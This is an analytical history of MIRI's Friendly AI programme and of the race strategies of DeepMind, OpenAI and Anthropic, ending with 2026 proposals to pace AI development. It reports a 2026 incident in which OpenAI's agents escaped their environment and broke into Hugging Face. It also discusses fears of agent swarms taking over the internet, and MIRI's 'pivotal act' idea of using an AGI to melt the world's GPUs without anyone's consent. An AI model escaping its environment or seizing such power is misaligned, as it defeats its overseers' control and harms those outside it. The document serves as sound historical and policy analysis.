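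The institute kept working on AGI after Yudkowsky stopped trying to build it. In 2008, the year he published his account of why he had stopped, it made a grant to help found OpenCog, an open-source project to build AGI. Goertzel directed the institute's work on the project.

Yudkowsky had also considered enhancing human intelligence. A reader of the 2008 post quoted a message of 9 December 2002 in which he said he would like to see research on it and would gladly contribute ideas, if anyone would spend at least $100 million a year and sort out the legal problems. He didn't think humanity was paying enough attention for that to happen, and meanwhile computers kept getting faster. It is unclear whether he wrote this before or after he changed his mind. Either way, he still chose AI partly because the alternative seemed too slow.

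### What the AI would be for

In 2004 Yudkowsky divided the problem of Friendly AI into three parts: keeping an AI's goal the same every time it rewrites itself, choosing a good goal, and finding a way for programmers to specify goals without accidentally wiping out humanity. He thought the last part was the hardest. He complained that people preferred to argue about which goal to choose before the other two problems were solved.

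Yudkowsky's own choice was "coherent extrapolated volition". He introduced it with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Giving Fred box A follows his decision but doesn't give him what he wants. Yudkowsky used "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew the facts.

The AI would do the same for everybody. It would work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It would act only where those wishes agreed. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. Preventing something should also take less agreement than making it happen. If human wishes turned out to be too chaotic to predict, the AI should leave the question open rather than guess, and call a programmer,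 suspend itself or shut down.

Yudkowsky didn't know how to calculate any of this, and called the central step "something complicated". But his goal had changed a great deal since 2000, when he was prepared to accept a superintelligence that found good reasons to replace humanity. By 2004, he wanted one that took its purposes from what people would want on reflection. He was still as hopeful about what superintelligence could do, but he no longer trusted it to choose its own goals.

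### Everyone, most people or one group

Yudkowsky did not call for everyone to stop building AI, though that was an obvious next step if AI might be dangerous. He explained why in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", his chapter on AI in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He had finished a draft two years earlier (Yudkowsky, 2006), and it opened with the warning that the greatest danger of AI is that people decide too early that they understand it.

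In the chapter, he sorted plans by how many people have to cooperate:

- A unanimous strategy needs everyone, so a single group that refuses can ruin it.
- A majoritarian strategy needs most of some large body, such as a country's voters or the members of the United Nations.
- A local strategy needs only one group with enough talent, determination and money for a particular task.

He considered unanimous strategies unworkable. He thought majoritarian ones sometimes succeed, but only after people have spent years building a movement, and only with luck and a public already willing to listen. He warned that history books mislead on this point because they focus on the movements that made a difference, and most never do. He wrote that people shouldn't bother with such a campaign unless they were willing to give their whole life to it, and that one life wouldn't be enough. He thought local strategies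 usually looked best, because raising $100 million is hard but much easier than changing global politics.

As long as a small team anywhere could build AGI, a worldwide ban would work only if everyone complied (a "unanimous" strategy). A single research group could try to build a Friendly AI first without that cooperation (a "local" strategy), so Yudkowsky chose that approach.

The argument depends on how many people can break a ban. If chip controls like those Barnett and Scher propose can work, a ban no longer needs everyone's cooperation. A bigger weakness is that the number of people who must cooperate measures how easy a plan is to start, not how safe it is, since a single group that gets Friendly AI wrong could destroy the world on its own.

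Wei Dai, a computer engineer, argued against the institute's plan for years. In the debate under *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (Dai, 2025), he described building a Friendly AI to take charge of the future as Yudkowsky's second idea, after accelerating AGI, and thought it was also seriously wrong. He argued that a small team working fast and in secret can't trust its own checking. Cryptographers have published proofs that their systems were secure, let every rival in the field examine them, and still discovered years later that a proof relied on a false assumption. Another participant replied that experts can sometimes know that a system is secure in certain respects, and that using a solution might be right if it survived full scrutiny. Dai's objection seems stronger for a secret project, because such a project gives up full scrutiny.

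### Shane Legg's objection

The sharpest challenge in 2008 came from Shane Legg, a New Zealand AI researcher who took the danger seriously. In the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he wrote that Yudkowsky seemed to plan to solve Friendliness first and then build a powerful AGI. Legg thought this was risky because someone who works on safety without a concrete design will probably miss important things. He also argued that if solving Friendliness takes longer than building the first AGI, someone else will probably build AGI first.

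Yudkowsky answered that the two steps were one, because "do the right thing" is the AI itself, not a part you add to it. He also denied that the race should affect the standard. He compared the problem to a sheer blank wall that was just as high however much time anyone had, and said that people who kept watching their rivals would never see it clearly.

Legg was not persuaded. He saw the institute as one small group among many, attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods. If it wasn't first, he thought, its work was unlikely to affect the future, and a provably safe design would be useless if an earlier machine had already killed everyone. He preferred a first AGI that "will only probably kill us" to one that almost certainly would, so he wanted to make the first one as safe as possible, whoever built it.

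Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, gave a reply that Yudkowsky said sounded like his own. Nesov agreed that if disaster was otherwise 99.9% certain, people should launch a design that they knew had a 1% chance of working. But he doubted that last-minute safety measures would get them even that far. Someone who has found the first 100 bits of a 150-bit key still has about a thousand trillion possible keys left. Finding ten more bits would reduce that to about a trillion, but the incomplete key still wouldn't open the lock.

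Legg and Nesov agreed that a small chance is better than none, but disagreed about whether partial safety gives you one. Being partly right doesn't open a lock, but most engineering tolerates some errors, so a bridge may still stand if its designer got some of the loads wrong. Neither had evidence about whether AGI is more like the lock or the bridge.

A reader posting as Yvain pointed out that a project more careful than its rivals should keep studying safety only until the last moment at which it could still beat them. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't expect much competition from careless projects. He thought anyone capable of succeeding would also be capable of seeing the danger and slowing down, as he had. He admitted that he was generalising from one case, his own, and called this hope the last thread by which humanity's fate was hanging.

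In 2001 Yudkowsky had assumed that people clever enough to build AI would be clever enough to build it safely, and he kept that assumption almost intact after he changed his mind. A later commenter pointed out two problems with it. Intelligent people can care less about the risks they impose on others, as some oil executives seem to, and an institution can push a conscientious person into going ahead anyway. Legg also fit the assumption poorly, since he understood the danger well enough to argue about it with Yudkowsky but co-founded the AGI company DeepMind two years later.

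## 2005 to 2020: the research programme for a safe design, and its failure

Yudkowsky still wanted the institute to build a Friendly AI once it knew how. From about 2006 to 2012, the institute worked mainly on finding people who might help, through an annual conference called the Singularity Summit and, from 2009, the discussion site LessWrong. It then looked for a safe design, at first through mathematics and from 2017 mainly through experimental programming.

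### From building an AI to making sure AI goes well

Timelines has collected the purposes that the institute stated on its tax returns, which became less and less of a promise to build something:

- 2000 to 2006: create a Friendly, self-improving AI.
- 2007 to 2009: "develop safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence", and foster a community of researchers.
- 2010 to 2012: develop "the theory and particulars" of safe self-improving AI, support other researchers, and improve humanity's odds of surviving new technology in general.
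- From 2013: "ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact".

The institute made its grant to OpenCog while the 2007 wording was in use. The company Novamente also gave the project a large body of code, and Google funded eleven interns to work on it in the summer of 2008. The institute lost interest in OpenCog after the institute's executive director left in 2009. Goertzel stepped down as research director in 2010, the year the institute began to promise theoretical work.

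The 2013 wording was a compromise. Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director, wrote in a footnote to MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013) that he was less confident than Yudkowsky that MIRI should try to build the AI itself. They agreed on four activities: research, raising awareness, advising others and, "as necessary", implementing a smarter-than-human intelligence with good goals. Muehlhauser hoped the last would never be necessary. Yudkowsky had been blunter, saying "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us" in a video posted in 2011 and transcribed by a participant in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*.

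MIRI has since been described in other ways. The EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* page gives its mission as developing "formal tools for the clean design and analysis" of AI systems, and *Transparency and Financials*, on MIRI's own website, described work towards a theory of extraordinarily reliable AI agents. The wording in its tax returns, however, has hardly changed. MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025), which covers 2024, still lists building a superhuman AI "as necessary" among the organisation's purposes, although the work it reports is governance research and public outreach. This is probably because nobody has read the wording closely in a decade, not because MIRI has a secret plan. The same paragraph has MIRI advising "researchers, leasers and laypeople", a misprint for "leaders" that dates from 2013.

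### A charity evaluator's objections

On 11 May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained on LessWrong why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute. He doubted that it was competent to do what it had set out to do. His doubt was fair, since the institute had, according to Timelines, lost $118,803 to theft by two former employees in 2009.

Karnofsky's best-known technical objection was that the institute neglected the difference between an agent and a tool. Google Maps works out a route and displays it, but the driver decides whether to take it. He thought people could build a very capable AI that likewise gave advice and left them to act on it. He considered this much safer than switching on an AI that pursued a supposedly Friendly goal, where any mistake in the theory could be catastrophic.

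Yudkowsky replied that a driver can check whether a route makes sense, but nobody could check a plan from a mind far cleverer than their own. He argued that the tool would have to pick out the consequences people would want to hear about, and that building one that could do this would already mean solving much of the Friendly AI problem. Muehlhauser, answering for the institute, accepted much of what Karnofsky had said about how it had been run.

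Karnofsky's tool AI lets a person refuse its advice, which gives some protection even if that person can't follow every step. But the protection weakens as the advice gets better, because someone who has benefited from many plans they didn't understand will probably approve the next one.

### What the mathematics was for

In April 2013, MIRI (2013) announced a shift to the mathematics of Friendly AI. A year later, MIRI (2014) estimated that perhaps fewer than five people in the world worked on Friendly AI full-time. It described the core challenge as "the design of stably self-improving AIs with desirable goals".

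Stability matters because an AI that rewrites itself gets many chances to go wrong. Suppose each rewrite has one chance in a thousand of damaging the AI's goals, independently of the others. After 1,000 rewrites, the chance that the goals are intact is about 37% (0.999 to the power of 1,000). After 10,000, it is less than one in 20,000. Ordinary testing can't bring the risk per rewrite low enough, so MIRI looked for something closer to proof.

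One of its problems shows how hard this is. In this problem, an AI takes an action only after proving, from a fixed set of axioms, that the action is safe. It designs a faster successor with the same axioms and rule. Approving the successor ought to be easy, because it is exactly as careful as the original.

1. Before switching the successor on, the AI must prove that everything the successor does will be safe.
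2. It can't check those actions one by one, because the point of the successor is to think of actions that the AI hasn't thought of. It knows only that the successor will have a proof of safety for each.
3. So it needs a general principle: if the axioms prove that an action is safe, then the action is safe. In symbols, this is □S(*b*) → S(*b*) for every action *b*, where S(*b*) means "*b* is safe" and □ means "the axioms prove that".
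4. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a system of this kind can prove □P → P only when it can already prove P. An AI that could prove the principle for every action could therefore prove that every action is safe, including releasing a plague, and its proofs would be worthless.

So the AI can't approve a successor that reasons as it does, at least not in this way. It could approve one that used weaker axioms, because a stronger system can be used to prove a weaker one sound. But that successor could approve only one with even weaker axioms. An AI that began with 100 levels of strength would have none left after 100 rewrites.

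MIRI's researchers tried to get round this by replacing proof with probability. At a workshop in November 2012, Paul Christiano and others found a way for a system to hold beliefs about its own beliefs that are accurate to within any margin of error greater than zero. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published "Logical Induction", a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. The method is far too slow for practical use, but it impressed outsiders. Open Philanthropy, the funder Karnofsky went on to run, had given MIRI $500,000 in August 2016 despite "strong reservations" about its technical research. In October 2017 it gave $3.75 million over three years, partly because a machine-learning researcher had reviewed "Logical Induction" very positively.

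### Did safety have to come first?

The mathematics would be useful only if someone built an AI that it applied to. Karnofsky raised this point in October 2013, when he met Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser and the researchers Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei (Amodei later co-founded the AI company Anthropic). Open Philanthropy published the transcript as *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014).

Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of approaching "a random AGI project 30 years from now" with results that would make its AI safe. He thought the project would need to have worked with great care from the start. Steinhardt thought it was more a matter of degree, and that the better the safety research was, the later in the process it could be added. Amodei asked whether it would be unsafe for a Friendly AI to include a vision system trained by Google whose inner workings nobody understood.

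Yudkowsky was mostly happy to include it, since such a system only forms beliefs about what it sees. He was frightened of using similar methods in the part of the AI that rewrites itself. He said that if you draw from the same barrel 1,000 times without a failure, you can trust the next draw, but 10,000 successes in simulation don't tell you what a system will do the first time it is superintelligent and acting in the real world, because the conditions have changed. Steinhardt objected that a system so blind to changed conditions wouldn't work, let alone be friendly. Yudkowsky answered that human brains came from the same sort of trial and error, and that they work but also break all the time. He gave the example of how people respond to high-fructose corn syrup.

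Muehlhauser conceded that the easiest and fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". The industry took the machine-learning route, so MIRI was working out the theory of a kind of machine that nobody with enough money was trying to build. Yudkowsky's fear about changed conditions applies to trained systems too, but even a complete solution to the successor problem would have needed a builder willing to start again with a different design.

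### Using one AI to stop the others

Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, required the first superintelligence to work out what all of humanity would want. According to a participant in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, who wasn't sure of the date, MIRI deliberately switched around 2016 to the smaller goal of a "Task AGI", a limited system that would carry out particular jobs and that people could correct. The most important job was a "pivotal act", an intervention large enough to end the danger from other people's AI, at least for a time.

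The examples included stopping every hostile superintelligence before it started, and copying human researchers into computers so they could think as fast as an AI. In conversations at MIRI, people also talked about melting all the world's GPUs, the chips that companies use to train AI. One participant remembered suggesting that the AI might make billions of dollars instead, and being told the act had to be much bigger.

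MIRI was therefore already planning to end the race years before it asked any government to do so. A pivotal act and a treaty to halt AI have the same purpose, which is to keep anyone from building a dangerous superintelligence until people have solved the rest of the problem. In a pivotal act, one group uses an obedient AGI to impose the halt on everyone else without needing their permission, whereas a treaty needs no AGI but requires governments to agree to impose the halt on themselves and each other. One defender of MIRI in the discussion called an international ban itself a pivotal act. MIRI wrote in its 2024 strategy update that until recently it had been much more hopeful about dealing with the spread of AGI through an aligned AI than through an international agreement.

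Permission is a large difference, though, because a government can leave or renegotiate a treaty but would have no say in whether its chips were melted. MIRI's researchers recognised part of the problem when they warned, in their article on Task AGI, that such a system would be a constant temptation to its users because it would do whatever they asked.

Participants disagreed about whether MIRI meant to carry out the act itself. Wei Dai first described the plan as building a Friendly AI "to take over the world", then changed the wording to "world-altering" after others objected. One critic of the original phrase saw an enormous difference between seizing power and publishing advice for whoever builds AGI first. Dai believed that Yudkowsky wanted to be personally involved more than anyone else at MIRI, and had the most influence there. MIRI kept its later research secret, which makes the disagreement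 hard to settle.

Dai also doubted that the act would work, arguing that if an AI burned all the GPUs, everyone would start building new ones the next day. To hold the race back for decades, the group would have to keep acting, and would gradually become something like an unelected world government for computing.

### The private engineering push

MIRI had made one attempt to work on mainstream methods. In July 2016 it announced a research agenda for machine-learning systems, but it put most of that aside a year later, after two of the researchers left and a third took leave. *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) announced that MIRI would spend the year on new directions that relied much more on writing and testing software.

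MIRI's researchers wanted an alternative to gradient descent, the standard way to train today's models, because it produces models whose workings developers can't read. They looked for "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" and for ways to build parts of thinking whose workings people could see. If they had succeeded, a developer could have checked an AI's goals by inspecting it. MIRI's recruits included Edward Kmett, a well-known programmer in Haskell, a language popular with mathematicians.

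In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its research private unless it had a reason to publish. It worried that a better understanding of how to build a mind would also help people who were careless about safety. Kmett, who went on working openly, expected the policy to put more pressure on the quality of his work because outsiders might judge all of MIRI by it. Donors also had less to judge MIRI by. Timelines records that MIRI's year-end fundraiser brought in $2.5 million in 2017 and $601,120 in 2019. MIRI named the secrecy as one possible cause of the drop, along with lower cryptocurrency prices and changes in tax law.

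### "Largely failed"

Soares gave up on the new directions in December 2020. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) he wrote that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Part of the reason was that progress was too slow. He thought the field had to succeed before AGI arrived, so a slow project was worth abandoning even if it might have succeeded eventually.

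He didn't know why the programme had failed. The team might have carried out the work badly, the problem might be too hard, or the theory might be wrong. Each explanation would affect the case for a halt differently. If the team was at fault, a better team could try again next year. If the problem is hard, researchers need much more time, and a halt is one way to get it. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because MIRI never published most of the work.

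The failure Soares described was limited to the research directions begun in 2017, and some of his colleagues stayed to try to rescue them. MIRI's mathematicians also carried on with their work. In the same update, MIRI praised two new results: Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames", a way of describing where an agent ends and its surroundings begin, and Vanessa Kosoy's "infra-Bayesianism", a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the possibilities you are considering. But MIRI had no more confidence in other people's proposals for alignment than in its own.

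A commenter on MIRI's 2024 strategy update thought the organisation had concluded too much from this. The commenter estimated that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever tried original ideas on the problem, and that many of them shared the same assumptions. Nineteenth-century physicists similarly spent decades looking for the ether, the substance they thought carried light, until Einstein showed that they didn't need it. The comparison supports more research by a wider variety of people, but it gives no reason to expect the breakthrough before someone builds a superintelligence, and Soares was worried about that timing.

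### Was it ever right to race?

Dai reopened the argument in December 2025 with *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, maintaining that MIRI's plan of around 2013 was bad even if alignment had turned out to be easy. Besides his objection to checking the work in secret, he complained that the team would have built its own disputed moral philosophy into the machine. He said the plan would have given a few people world-altering power, and that most of the world would have rejected it if asked. He also thought it had encouraged others, including the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race, and had made it harder for people calling for a pause to be heard. He preferred to delay AI while cloning or embryo selection produced more geniuses to work on the problem.

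Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued the other side, partly as devil's advocate. He doubted that DeepMind's founders ever saw MIRI as a rival, since the two groups used such different methods. If anything had sped up the race, he argued, it was Yudkowsky's talks and introductions, which didn't require him to try to build an AI. He also argued that more geniuses would speed up dangerous AI along with safe AI, as existing geniuses already had. He thought it was unfair to list the faults of a plan that its supporters had always called the least bad one available, and that a large international project would probably use untested moral philosophy and concentrate power too.

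MIRI abandoned its design in 2020, and its defenders could point to that decision. Carl Shulman, who worked on strategy for MIRI, had argued about fourteen years before the debate that a small team's great advantage was its ability to abandon a design it couldn't show to be safe. But MIRI stopped because it was making no progress, which is easier than stopping with a finished machine that looks safe and rivals close behind. Dai's fear was about the harder situation, which MIRI never got close enough to face.

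Others replied that people could work on a safe design and campaign for a ban on dangerous ones at the same time, so they did not have to choose between racing and stopping. Even a successful ban, they said, would only give researchers more time to find a solution. By "racing" they meant finding that solution as fast as possible, not necessarily before anyone else. Their critics agreed that both efforts were worthwhile but thought it mattered which had priority, because money and talented people are limited. They argued that MIRI put too little into governance because it treated building a Friendly AI as the main plan, and that public calls for a stop might otherwise have come a year or two sooner.

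## 2010 to 2026: the companies founded to build AI safely

In 2010, without waiting for a finished theory of Friendliness, Legg founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former games designer, and Mustafa Suleyman, an entrepreneur. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others started OpenAI in 2015, and a group of former OpenAI employees started Anthropic in 2021. Each company had founders who thought advanced AI might be catastrophic and decided to help build it.

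### DeepMind and the Singularity Summit

DeepMind's stated aim was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. This was optimistic and left out safety, but the founders expressed their worries elsewhere. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, Legg ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, just ahead of an engineered disease. When Google bought the company in 2014, the founders asked for an ethics board to oversee its work.

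DeepMind got some of its early money from people connected to the Singularity Institute. Legg and Hassabis both spoke at the Singularity Summit in August 2010. Yudkowsky introduced them to Peter Thiel, an investor and one of the institute's main donors. Thiel became an early backer, as did Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype who also gave to the institute. Altman wrote in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing a critic and had no role at DeepMind, but he has first-hand knowledge of OpenAI's founding.

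DeepMind gained contacts and a sense of what was at stake in AI from the institute, but its researchers trained neural networks instead of adopting the institute's mathematical approach.

### OpenAI and the fear of a single owner

In a May 2015 email to Musk, Altman argued for joining the race to build AI. The email became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Altman thought that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google, which by then owned DeepMind, to develop it first.

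In a gentler public announcement that December, the founders promised to advance AI "in the way that is most likely to benefit humanity as a whole" and to spread it widely. Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that he expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence, but that everyone would be able to use it. Levy asked what would happen if Dr Evil used it. Altman answered that most people are good, and that many AIs working to stop the occasional bad actor would be safer than one AI a billion times more powerful than anything else.

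The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander discussed the interview in *Should AI Be Open?* and thought the founders were guarding against the wrong danger. They assumed that somebody would control the AI. He thought humanity would be very lucky if anyone, even Dr Evil, had usable control over the first superintelligence. He imagined a race between Dr Good, who tests his AI for as long as it takes, and Dr Amoral, who only wants to finish first. If Dr Good publishes his work while he is still testing it, Dr Amoral can download it and switch it on. Alexander accepted that openness would make sense if AI improved slowly and was easy to control, because a monopoly would then be the main danger.

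OpenAI later moved towards his view. In its 2018 charter, it said it expected to publish less over time. It also promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project with similar values that came close to building AGI first. In 2023 it withheld the technical details of GPT-4, citing both competition and safety.

### Anthropic and the "Race to the Top"

Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, left because he feared the company did not take the downsides of AI seriously enough, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. His links to the institute's circle are looser than Legg's. He argued about strategy with Yudkowsky in 2013, and Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that he joined the field in 2014 because he thought AI would become the best way to speed up medical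 research, and that he was working on its risks by 2016.

Anthropic has called its position "a calculated bet". It argued that if powerful AI is coming regardless, "it's better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier" than to leave the frontier to developers who care less about safety.

Amodei denies that this means building safe AI before someone else builds the unsafe kind. He wants a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that it can be careful and still succeed, and its rivals copy its practices. For example, when someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Unlike Yudkowsky's old plan, Amodei's does not need one team to win outright.

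### Four premises

The argument that careful people should join the race rests on these claims:

1. Someone will build AGI, whatever careful people do.
2. A careful company can stay at or near the front.
3. A company at the front can make the outcome safer.
4. Its arrival does not speed up everyone else enough to cancel the gain.

Some invented figures show how easily the answer can change. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 40% if the careful company stays out. If it joins, the risk is 20% if it finishes first and, because of the extra competition, 50% if another company does. If its chance of finishing first is *q*, the total risk is 0.2*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*), so joining helps only if *q* is above one third. If competition also makes the careful company take less care over safety, raising its own risk to 35%, *q* must be above two thirds.

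The claim that AGI was coming anyway was weakest when DeepMind's founders acted on it. Few investors would fund AGI in 2010, so an introduction to Thiel was valuable. By 2015 Altman could point to Google and DeepMind as evidence for the claim, and by 2021 Amodei's group could point to OpenAI. People who thought the race was inevitable kept founding new companies that joined it. The race might have happened without them, since neural networks were already succeeding in university laboratories and large companies had noticed. But treating it as inevitable also meant assuming that no government would step in, and hardly anyone had asked a government to do so before 2023.

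Alexander thought Dr Amoral would win any fair race, because skipping the tests saves time. Suppose two equally able companies each need six months to develop a model, and one adds two months of testing. After three years the careless company has finished six models and the careful one is halfway through its fifth. To keep up, the careful company would have to do six months of development in four months.

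All three companies were still among the top laboratories in 2026, according to VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026). It is less clear whether they stayed careful enough. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, then wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

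Some evidence suggests that a leading company can improve its rivals' conduct. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to "embedded evaluators", outsiders with employee-like access who check whether a company keeps its safety promises. OpenAI has since allowed at least some form of them, according to *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That looks like the imitation Amodei predicted, although politicians were pressing both companies by then. Imitation also helps only as far as the practice works, and an evaluator who finds a dangerous model still needs somebody who knows how to fix it.

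Amodei partly concedes that joining the race speeds it up. He writes that the Race to the Top works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field", and calls this a real tension. He believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, and says the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The tension grows once AI helps to build AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025.

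In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws criticized a "rush to build highly capable AI systems before solving problems of alignment and safety". Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry that month and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, 2026). Nobody can measure how fast AI would have advanced without these companies. But a company that joins a race to make it safer should have to show that it has done so, and the best evidence so far is a set of shared practices that OpenAI's own chief scientist considers insufficient.

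### The builders ask for a brake

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that there was a real risk that AI's abilities would grow faster than people could understand or control them. Because each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, the employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

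An open letter asking Washington for a way to slow AI had 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026), and the total later passed 1,300. Amodei and Pachocki signed, as did many of the best-known researchers, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces an early count of 546 signatures from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google and DeepMind, or about 10%, 3% and 2% of their staff, based on LinkedIn numbers.

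The signatories were not yet asking for a slowdown. They wanted the tools to be ready in case anyone needed them, which people with very different aims could agree to. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". A colleague who posts as viemccoy opposed a stop but signed anyway, and promised to fight any attempt at a permanent pause.

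Soares called the letter "decent by the standards of 2024" but too soft. He objected to its opening, which presents AI as a route to a better future, though not a guaranteed one. He said experts disagree over whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%, and that a bridge would be closed at once if engineers were this divided over its safety. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who supported the letter, agreed with much of this but thought the letter had to be vague to get so many signatures.

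Amodei went further on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called on companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly. He argued that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He also pointed to the Hugging Face break-in, in which a swarm of agents had attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

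His plan began with embedded evaluators. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law made such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Musk, whose company also builds frontier models, wrote within about an hour that "Dario is right". Altman agreed that afternoon. Hassabis said that evening that the direction was correct but the details needed work (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. By early December, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement.

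On 30 November Amodei outlined a possible law. It would require risk assessments, independent testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also set a speed limit on AI that improves itself and create powers to control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. The government could block a training run or a release. The speed limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Anthropic would begin with a voluntary 14-day wait, and had already delayed early training of its next model by six weeks.

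### Why pacing is not a halt

Amodei wrote in September that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Under Anthropic's version of his waiting period, the company can finish training a new model and immediately use it for work other than making future models more capable. Its researchers can meanwhile pursue that goal with the previous model. The wait ends after 14 days, whatever anyone has learned by then, whereas MIRI's halt would stop the dangerous training itself and has no end date. Amodei's plan comes closest to a halt in letting the government block training runs, but the government would block particular projects while the rest of the field continued.

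Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tried to estimate the effect with a forecasting group's model of how AI might speed up its own development. In the simulation, a 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delays are short because the model researchers can still use is only slightly worse than the newest one. This is one simulation of something that has never happened, but the wait alone seems unlikely to provide the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped to gain from pacing.

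Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After the November essay, he decided that slowing to 85 km/h would have been more accurate (Häggström 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Amodei did call the 14-day wait a small first step, and it was only one of his proposals.

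Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. In September he also argued that democracies should slow down by no more than their lead over China, or Chinese projects would overtake them.

The point about China is a strong objection to a halt in the democracies alone, but a much weaker one to a worldwide halt that each side can verify, which is what MIRI wants. Amodei could reasonably doubt that such a halt will happen. He also argued that a pause made little sense in 2023, because studying the models of that time to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models, he wrote, are "an almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well. Someone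 could accept both claims about the models and conclude that 2026 is a good time to pause.

The main disagreement is over Amodei's belief that people can build AI safely. He said that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". MIRI shares his optimism about the goal, but already believes that people can't build AI safely, at least with present methods.

On the same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed something closer to a pause. They wanted shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. A company that could not do this would have to stay where it was until it could, however long that took. They also warned that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it was vastly beyond their understanding. In 2015 Altman had expected OpenAI to build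 AI that surpassed human intelligence and give it to everyone.

### Are the companies protecting themselves?

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. He argued that a large laboratory can afford the fixed costs of audits and evaluators, but the makers of many small custom models cannot.

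Anthropic's timing has encouraged such suspicions. Scientific American reported that the company called in June for preparations for a coordinated slowdown, days after it had confidentially filed to go public, and that a recent funding round had valued it at nearly $1 trillion. Still, a company can profit from a good rule, and the strength of Sacks's point depends on whom the law covers. A wait that applies only to frontier models would not delay a firm that adapts a small one. Exempting small models from the law's other requirements too would answer him more fully, but VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and strip of safeguards.

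Distrust of the companies can also be a reason for stricter regulation. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) thought President Trump was wrong to say that AI needed no regulation, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, which may give lawmakers a chance to write their own rules.

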